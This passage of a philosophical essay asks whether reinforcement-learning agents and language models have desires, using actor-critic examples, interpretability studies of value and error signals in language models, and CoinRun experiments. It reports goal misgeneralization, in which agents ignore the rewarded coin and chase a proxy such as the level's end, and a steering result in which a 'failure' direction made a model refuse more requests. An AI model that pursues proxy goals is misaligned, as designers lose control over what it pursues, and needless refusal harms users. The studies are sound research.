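| Set both learning rates to 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the reward function | No | Yes | Yes |
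| Delete the critic | No | No | Yes |

The agent behaves the same way throughout, because a standard actor selects actions using only its stored preferences. On an action-based theory, the agent would keep any desire it had through every stage, provided it also kept any beliefs the theory requires. The reward theories imply that it could lose the desire without behaving differently.

On the original theory, setting the learning rates to 0 need not end the desire. A glass wrapped in padding is still fragile, since it would break if someone unwrapped it and dropped it. Likewise, juice would drive learning in this agent if someone restored its two learning rates. Similarly, when Grove's team silenced the dopamine neurons of mice that had just drunk, the mice did not learn to prefer the drink, but they presumably still wanted water. The connections that make up the standing desire on Schroeder's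 account were still there, so the desire can survive a temporary loss of the signal.

Deleting the reward function is like taking out the bulb in Pober's light bulb example, whereas setting the learning rates to 0 is like a power cut. To resume training, developers would have to supply a new reward function, which need not reward juice. The critic would still predict rewards from juice, but nothing would make juice itself a reward. The original theory therefore implies that the intrinsic desire for juice is gone.

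Schroeder could accept this and say that the agent now presses the lever out of habit. That is plausible for an agent with two actions, but less plausible for a deployed language model that tries a new approach when its first one fails, because people usually treat such flexibility as a sign that someone wants a result.

Berridge and Robinson's rats stopped eating after permanently losing nearly all the dopamine supply to the striatum, whereas a standard agent, once frozen, keeps pressing for juice without its critic. A discarded critic therefore lacks the influence on action that helped lead Schroeder to base desire on the dopamine system.

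### Errors in a model with fixed weights

A language model can also learn within a single run, because earlier text affects what it writes next. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for temporal-difference errors in a model learning this way. They gave Llama 3 70B a game in which it chose left or right twice. The first choice brought no reward but determined which rewards the second could bring. The model's text recorded its choices and rewards, and its weights stayed fixed. Over 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven, it did much better than chance and often found the best strategy. Q-learning predicted its choices better than a rule based only on immediate rewards.

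The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity down into separate features. In one layer, one feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the error a Q-learning agent would have computed. When they switched this feature off, the model did worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least related to the error did not make its choices look less like Q-learning. So something like a temporal-difference error was present while the model acted, and it affected the model's behaviour.

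This comes close to what the original theory requires, since a reported reward contributed to a signal that changed later choices. But the prompt included an instruction to maximise reward. If the model wanted the reward, that instruction had produced the desire, which might have lasted only as long as the text of the game. Afterwards, the weights may retain a readiness to pursue whatever goal the next prompt contains.

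Demircan's team also had Llama predict the moves of other agents that were learning to cross a small grid. Four features had correlations of at least 0.75 with those agents' errors, and switching them off made Llama's predictions worse. The rewards went to the other agents, so a model can compute a reward error without wanting the reward. In a third task, which had no rewards at all, some features matched errors in predicting a sequence of places on a network. Similarly, Costa's rats had dopamine responses to unexpected sounds that had no consequences.

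### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that some units in language models, called "value neurons", track value, and that others, called "dopamine neurons", track temporal-difference errors.

The value neurons were found with a probe, a small network trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would answer correctly. The probe still predicted about as well with more than 99% of its inputs removed. Across four models and two sets of problems, a correct answer had a higher predicted value than an incorrect one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone gave 62%, so part of the prediction may reflect how hard a question looks.

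Switching these units off had much larger effects. One model normally solved 75.2% of a set of maths problems. Setting 1% of the units in a single layer to 0 reduced its average accuracy to 20.3% when they were value neurons and to 74.6% when they were chosen at random. Switching off the value neurons in one layer also reduced accuracy on other reasoning problems but barely affected the recall of facts. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen units may overlap with units that have unusually high activity. The model may have needed those units to reason, whether or not they represented value.

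To study the dopamine neurons, the researchers divided answers into paragraphs and had the model finish each answer many times from the end of each paragraph. If the model succeeded 40% of the time before a paragraph and 80% after it, the error for that paragraph was 0.4 without discounting. A second probe could estimate large errors from a small set of units. One unit's activity peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake.

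The researchers also used this probe to choose among four possible continuations after each paragraph. This raised average accuracy across three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. An outside program read the units and chose the next paragraph, whereas dopamine in an animal acts directly on the brain's connections. To show that these units work like dopamine in Schroeder's theory, researchers would need evidence that the units' activity changes what the model is later disposed to do.

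### Success and failure before any reward training

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied how reward training affects a language model's internal activity. They trained models to move through a maze of emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. In the main version, reaching a ruler brought a positive reward, reaching a card index brought a negative one, and receipts marked the ordinary path. For each of the two rewarded tiles, they took the model's average activity on routes that ended there and subtracted its average activity on other routes. This gave one direction in the model's activity for success and another for failure.

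The two directions were nearly opposite. Comparing only successes with failures would have guaranteed this result, but the researchers also included routes that ended on the ordinary path. According to Han's summary on LessWrong, success and failure also pointed in opposite directions when each was compared with the ordinary path alone. A later reproduction, *functional wellbeing*, found the directions only partly opposite, with a cosine of −0.54, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

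Adding the failure direction to a model's activity made the model describe itself more negatively, question its reasoning, refuse more requests and express less confidence. Adding the success direction had the opposite effects. Both directions also affected models that had never been exposed to the maze, and similar effects appeared in models trained only to predict text. The effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reward training with training on examples. They conclude that reward training uses an existing representation of how well things are going for the system's goals, but they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

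This makes it unlikely that the directions simply record the errors that trained the model in the maze. A model might learn to represent success and failure from text about people succeeding and failing. In a reply to a reader, Han doubted that the trained model likes the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team had not studied this rigorously. If Han is right, the reward training taught the model how to act in the maze but did not give it a general desire for the emoji.

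Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, distinguishes two possible functions of a value signal: changing stored values or policies after an outcome, and guiding a choice at the moment of decision. The original reward theory requires the first, and Pober's requires the second. Williams finds no evidence that the directions in Han's study change stored values or policies, because an outside program applied the reward directly to the weights. The directions might guide choices by determining whether the model continues or changes course, but Han's team did not find separate values for the different options.

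*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) supports the idea that such a signal affects persistence. The study used simulated conversations in which a model had to discover a hidden rule, and compared the model's activity before and after each point where its text satisfied the rule. This comparison gave a direction that tracked the model's estimate of its chance of success. Pushing activity towards the low end of this direction made the model backtrack more often in maths problems, and pushing it towards the high end had the opposite effect. This resembles the direct influence on action that Schultz's team had suggested for dopamine.

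But someone can be certain of finishing a chore they would rather not do, so confidence of success is not the same as desire. When Jiang's team trained models to choose a particular word, the word's score on this axis rose after the model had chosen it. But raising an option's score before the choice did not make the model choose it more often.

### A direction that controls choices

A frozen model might still have desires on Pober's theory if the actor itself contained expectations of reward. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, found that the actor contains at least the information needed for such expectations. A simple probe of the model's own activity predicted its expected reward about as well as a separate critic, and often better. Deleting the critic therefore leaves some information about expected reward in the model, but a network can contain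 information without using it.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in a model's activity that can control its choices. They repeatedly asked models to choose between two tasks, gave each task a score based on the choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the models' activity. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they then pushed activity for one task up along the probe's direction and activity for the other task down. Depending on which way they pushed, the chance that the model chose a given task ranged from about 1% to 99%. Pushing along a random direction had no effect.

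This is closer to what Pober needs, because it concerns the options themselves and can affect the choice between them. But Williams points out that removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices essentially unchanged, so it is at most part of the mechanism. Pushing activity along the direction also had no effect on the choices of a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

The scores also depended on the character the model was playing. As a helpful assistant, Gemma scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but a prompt telling it to be evil reversed the order. The same direction could control choices under both characters, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences underneath them, so the model differs from an actor who plays a poisoner without wanting to poison anyone. Anyone who counts the scores as desires would have to say either that a few words in a prompt can reverse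 what the model wants or that the desires belong to the character.

It is also unclear whether the direction represents expected reward. The researchers derived it from the model's choices, so it may correspond to an actor's preferences instead of a critic's estimates. One could test this by letting the model choose a task it scores highly, giving it a poor reward each time, and checking whether the score falls before the model stops choosing the task.

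## What an agent's critic says about what it desires

If an agent's critic realises desires, perhaps because the agent uses it to compare options before acting, we still need a rule for inferring the object of a desire from the critic's output. That output is only a number, but a desire is for something, such as a coin or a drink of juice.

### A coin that always lies by the wall

Imagine an agent that runs from left to right through the levels of a video game. During training, a coin always lies against the wall at the right-hand end, and touching it gives a reward of 1 and ends the level. The critic receives two features, each of which is 1 when the thing is near and 0 otherwise, and multiplies each by a weight:

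V = w₁ × (coin near) + w₂ × (wall near)

The coin and the wall always appear together, so V at the end of the level is w₁ + w₂. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict the reward perfectly, such as 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2.

Learning settles on one pair of weights. Because the level ends at the coin, the error δ there is the reward minus V, and each weight changes by αδ times its feature. If both weights start at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.25, the first coin gives an error of 1 and raises both weights to 0.25. V is then 0.5, so the second coin gives an error of 0.5 and raises both weights to 0.375. Both weights approach 0.5 because they start equal and the two features never differ during training. If someone then moves the coin to the middle of the level, V will be 0.5 at the coin and 0.5 at the bare wall.

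The split need not be equal. Suppose the wall fills more of the screen, so its feature is 2 instead of 1. Each error then changes the wall's weight twice as much as the coin's, and the critic multiplies the wall's weight by 2 when it computes V. The weights end up at 0.2 for the coin and 0.4 for the wall, so the coin contributes 0.2 to the value and the wall 0.8. If the wall alone had predicted the full reward from the start, the error would have been 0 from the first trial and the critic would never have learned about the coin. Kamin's rats failed to learn about the added sound for the same reason.

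### Rules for deciding what the value is about

Under one rule, the value is about whatever it rises and falls with. This rule can't distinguish the coin from the wall in training. After the coin moves, the result depends on where the agent happens to go. Suppose that in 100 new levels the agent reaches the wall every time but passes close to the coin in only 25. Counting each encounter once, a value of 0.5 occurs 125 times, and the agent is at the wall in 80% of those cases. If the agent took a route that passed more coins, the rule would give a different result, even though the critic would be the same.

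Another rule is based on what the reward tracked while the critic was learning. Philosophers call theories of this kind *teleosemantic* because they derive what a state represents from the job that evolution or learning shaped it to do. Shea's version, which appears in Tan's thesis, favours the coin as what the critic represents, because responding to the wall helped the agent only because coins lay beside walls. On this rule, a critic that gives a bare wall a value of 0.5 is wrong about coins.

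But suppose one programmer rewards the agent for touching the coin and another rewards an identical agent for touching the wall. Both agents receive the same rewards in training and learn the same weights. The rule gives them different desires even though they are internally identical.

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes a related problem for Fred Dretske's theory. Dretske holds that reinforcement learning gives an internal state the function of indicating whatever made it useful. If the state must have accompanied its object without exception during learning, the theory leaves too little room for the mistakes real learners make all the time. If a looser match is enough, too many objects qualify. A state that controls a bird's feeding might indicate houseflies, flies, prey or small dark moving specks. In the coin example, even the strict requirement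 leaves two candidates, because the coin and the wall both match perfectly.

Another rule is to examine the critic's internals to see which features drive its output. This rule can distinguish critics that the other rules treat alike, as the table shows.

| What fixes the object of the value? | Equal features (coin 0.5, wall 0.5) | Conspicuous wall (coin 0.2, wall 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| What V goes up and down with in training | Coin and wall | Coin and wall |
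| What the reward tracked in training | Coin | Coin |
| Which features drive V | Coin and wall equally | Mostly the wall |

However, looking inside the critic helps only if we already know what its features represent. The feature labelled "coin near" might detect yellow discs instead, and then we face the same question about the feature that we had about the critic's output.

### Training again with the coin moved

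Further training can separate the coin from the wall. Suppose that in each round the agent visits a coin away from the wall, for a reward of 1, and a wall without a coin, for a reward of 0. Each visit ends a level, and α is still 0.25.

| Rounds | V at the coin alone | V at the wall alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

All the rules now imply that the agent desires the coin, but they differ on what it desired before. If the reward during learning determines the object of desire, the agent wanted the coin all along and has become better at recognising it. If the features that drive V determine the object, the agent used to want both things and has stopped wanting one of them.

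Buckner instead looks to future learning, proposing that a state represents whatever learning from prediction errors reliably tends to bring it into better contact with over time. If later levels separate the coin from the wall, the critic's value was already about the coin at round 0, because learning was going to make it track the coin. But if every later level keeps the coin by the wall, the error stays at 0 and the critic never improves its contact with either. If the programmer starts to reward the wall, learning will make the value track the wall. Buckner appeals to the most likely stable future, which is hard to identify for an agent whose programmer can change the game at any time. An agent that has stopped learning has no future learning to determine what its states represent. Buckner also developed the theory for whole animals that can detect their own mistakes, not for a component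 such as a critic.

### What real critics respond to

The example simplifies the real game CoinRun, in which an agent must get past enemies, buzzsaws and pits of lava to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined an agent trained on CoinRun. The agent had trained for about two billion steps with PPO, an actor-critic method, and a single network produced both its policy and its value estimate. Because only the coin gave reward, the value estimate amounted to the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

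The researchers used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's activity contributes to an output. They found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and walls and that raised or lowered the value. At one point, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. At another point, it fell from 94% to 85% when the network misidentified the crouching agent as a buzzsaw.

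Calling these events mistakes assumes an answer to the question of what the coin feature represents. They are mistakes only if its function is to detect coins. If it represents whatever activates it, it correctly detected a curved yellow-brown shape by a wall.

To check their reading of the features, the researchers edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its failures from other causes hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised the figure to 32.2%, so the edited agent must still have had some other way of detecting them. The edit is better evidence than attribution alone, because changing the feature changed what the agent did.

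The features were recognisable only in agents that had trained on many different levels. When an agent had trained on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, apparently because it had memorised how much time was left. Its features picked out irrelevant background objects. It would be hard to name anything in the game that such a critic valued. The researchers suspect that varied training produces recognisable features in general, but they call the hypothesis highly unproven.

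The coin was at the end of every level this agent played. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents the same way and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The team calls this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded.

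The team also tested the critic by comparing its average output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the terms of the simple example, almost all of this critic's weight was on the wall and almost none was on the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler or appear more often, much as the conspicuous wall received most of the credit in the calculation above.

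This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a coin feature raised the value, but that finding came from levels in which every coin was at the end, so the feature might have depended on the surroundings as well as the coin. When members of Langosco's team ran the earlier study's published network with the coin moved, that agent ignored the coin too. The new levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, so unfamiliar graphics may explain part of the change. Finding a feature that responds to coins doesn't show that an agent will pursue them.

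### When the actor and critic disagree

Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's value was highest just before the agent reached the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. But all 114 times it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

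Each theory of desire implies that this agent wants something different. If the programmer's rule counts as part of the agent, the original reward theory implies that it wants coins, which it ignores. If the critic's estimates are its desires, it wants to be at the wall, which it always leaves. An action-based theory implies that it wants to go right. People sometimes act against what they want, usually because of temptation or habit. This case looks more like habit, because only the actor's own training competes with the wall. The separation between V and the choice of action also matters in practice, because a designer who inferred the agent's desires from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

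Varied training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for moved coins much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the main result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained with the coin at the right, then saw levels with moved coins but no rewards. The training rewards were not enough to determine the true reward, so the agent produced two hypotheses about it, and a person could choose between them by looking at example images.

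Sometimes we cannot tell from an agent's past rewards what it desires. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 cases that the team counted. The agent had been rewarded for reaching yellow lines, and neither object was a yellow line. Its choice depended on whether colour or shape was easier for its network to use.

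More recent work suggests that actors and critics tend to learn different things even when nothing has gone wrong. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared most of a network with agents in which each had its own. In a set of video games that includes CoinRun, the separate critic's internal activity carried 35% more information than the shared network's about which training level the agent was in, and 48% less about which action it had taken. The separate actor's activity carried 20% less information than the shared network's about the level and 23% more about the action.

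Garcin and colleagues explain the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To choose well, it needs to know only whether the current part is defective. To predict its future reward, it also needs to know how many parts are left. If each correct decision brings a reward of 1 and the agent makes no mistakes, V without discounting is 10 with ten parts left and 2 with two left, although the right decision about the current part is the same. If V is a desire, the agent seems to want a long line of parts, which it can't bring about. People also want things they can't influence, so this isn't absurd, but it means that one can't always check what a critic values by watching what the agent does.

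### Stepping stones

Even a critic that tracked the right objects would not show which of them the agent wanted for their own sake. Suppose opening a chest gives a reward of 1 and requires a key, and γ is 0.9. If the agent has just picked up a key and will open the chest on its third step from now, the value of its state is 0.81. A state that leads directly to a reward of 0.81 on the next step has the same value. The critic stores only that number in both cases, so the value doesn't distinguish a means to a reward from something rewarded in itself.

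A designer could add a separate estimate of the immediate reward, which would be 0 for picking up the key and 1 for opening the chest. Schroeder's test is another way to tell them apart, since the key's value would fade if chests stopped bringing rewards. But a standard critic has no separate estimate of immediate reward, and Schroeder's test requires further training.

Langosco's team built a maze game in which an agent collects keys to open chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted reward. The game displayed pictures of the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and occasionally the agent spent the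 rest of the game trying to reach them.

Someone watching this agent might conclude that it wanted keys for their own sake. By Schroeder's test, it probably did not, because the value of surplus keys should fall with more training in the new mazes. The two judgements differ because the agent was no longer learning when it went after the useless keys, so it kept a habit it had formed when collecting keys was useful.

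Arpaly and Schroeder also recognise desires that are neither intrinsic nor instrumental. Pober describes these *realizer* desires as wanting a particular thing because it is an instance of a kind that one wants. For example, Juan desires his partner's smile as a form of approval. A critic with a general coin feature has something similar, because a single weight gives value to every coin. The critic in the juice example has nothing like this because it keeps a separate number for each state, so what it learns about one drop of juice doesn't carry over to juice in a new place.

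### Values that change with skill

Value is also *conditional on a certain policy* (Haas 2023, *The Evaluative Mind*), so a critic's estimates should change when the agent's behaviour does. Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with a coin worth 1 on the left and a pit worth 0 on the right. If the actor goes left half the time, the correct value of the fork is 0.5. If training then raises the probability of going left to 0.9, the correct value rises to 0.9.

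The reward for the coin has not changed, and it would be odd to say that the agent now wants the coin more. Someone learning to bake doesn't want bread more as their baking improves. The value has risen because the agent has become more likely to get the coin. This makes V a poor measure of the strength of a desire, even when everyone agrees on what the desire is for. Q-learning avoids this particular problem because it estimates value as if the agent will choose the best available action at every later step.

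### What a single number leaves out

A value of 0.5 might come from a guaranteed reward of 0.5, from an even chance of a reward of 1, or from a coin and a wall that would each contribute 0.25, and we can't tell which from the number alone. The blog post *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) makes a related point about brains. Many neuroscientists think the brain compares options on a common scale of value, but the brain must also connect each value to the action, cue or object that has it.

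Schroeder's theory explains what a desire is for by appeal to a representation rather than the signal. The representation's connection to the reward system makes it a desire. Juan wants approval because a representation of approval feeds into his learning signal.

Applying this approach to the coin critic would mean examining its features and their weights. The weight on "coin near" would connect a representation of the coin to the value, and the weight on "wall near" would do the same for the wall. But these connections are learned, and both weights would fall to 0 if the rewards stopped, so neither is an intrinsic desire by Schroeder's test. The weights are more relevant to desire on Pober's view, which identifies desire with expected reward, though an agent would also have to use the resulting value when it acts.

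The answer also depends on whether the agent has representations with definite contents. In the network that Hilton's team studied, some features matched a single kind of object, but one responded to "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and another to "agent or enemy moving right". If a feature like these two raised the critic's value estimate, no ordinary description of what the agent wanted would quite fit, and people might have no word for it.

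### What the error represents

Even if the object of a desire doesn't come from the learning signal, the signal might represent something else. Nicholas Shea argued that reward prediction errors represent facts about other representations. The 2014 blog post, which shares its title with Shea's paper, explains the idea with a price tag. Someone who says that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is talking about the tag itself, while someone who says that the price is lower than last week is talking about what the tag represents. Shea counts a state as a *metarepresentation*, a representation of a representation, if its correctness depends on what another representation represents.

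According to Shea, a prediction error passes this test and has two kinds of content. It indicates how much the agent's expectation differs from the reward it has just received. It also instructs the system to raise or lower the expectation in proportion to the difference. In the coin example, an error of 0.5 at a coin away from the wall would mean that the estimate of 0.5 was 0.5 too low and that the critic should raise it.

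Tan defends this reading for actor-critic agents against the alternative that the error represents the gap between the reward and its true average. If the critic's estimate for the machine that pays 0 or 2 with equal chances is already 1, the true average, then a payment of 2 is 1 above the average but gives no reason to change the estimate. Tan concludes that the error must be about the agent's own estimate. Yet the gap between the payment and the estimate is also 1, and the critic does raise its accurate estimate, to 1.25 if α is 0.25. So the error can represent the gap correctly while its instruction makes the estimate worse. Such instructions help only on average, over many payments.

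The blog post describes a simplified model in which the reward comes immediately. Shea's interpretation seems even more natural for the error at the light in the trained juice agent. That error comes entirely from the critic's estimates, so there is no reward for it to be about.

Carrie Figdor's *Shannon + Friston = Content* argues that prediction errors are evaluations, not representations. It builds on Brian Skyrms's theory that a signal's content is how much it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. If a signal raises the probability of fire from 0.5 to 0.9, its content is the change, not the resulting 0.9. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that a receiver needs information about how the world probably is, not about how far the probabilities have moved. Figdor replies that changes are just what a system needs if it already has predictions to adjust. This is also true of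 a critic, since an error of 0.5 would be useless without the old estimate, but the critic has that estimate and needs only the correction.

In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) study a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. They hold that an error represents the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicted. On their account, a signal gets its content from the jobs of the parts that send and receive it, and a part can get its job from explicit design as well as from evolution or learning. An error signal in a computer program could therefore represent something even though a programmer put it there.

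These accounts differ on whether the error is a representation and whether it concerns only the agent's estimates or also the world, but the error isn't about coins on any of them. If the agent expected no reward, an error of 1 would have the same content whether the agent found a coin or opened a chest. The critic can assign the credit correctly only because it also records which features were active at the time, and in the original training levels these always included the wall.
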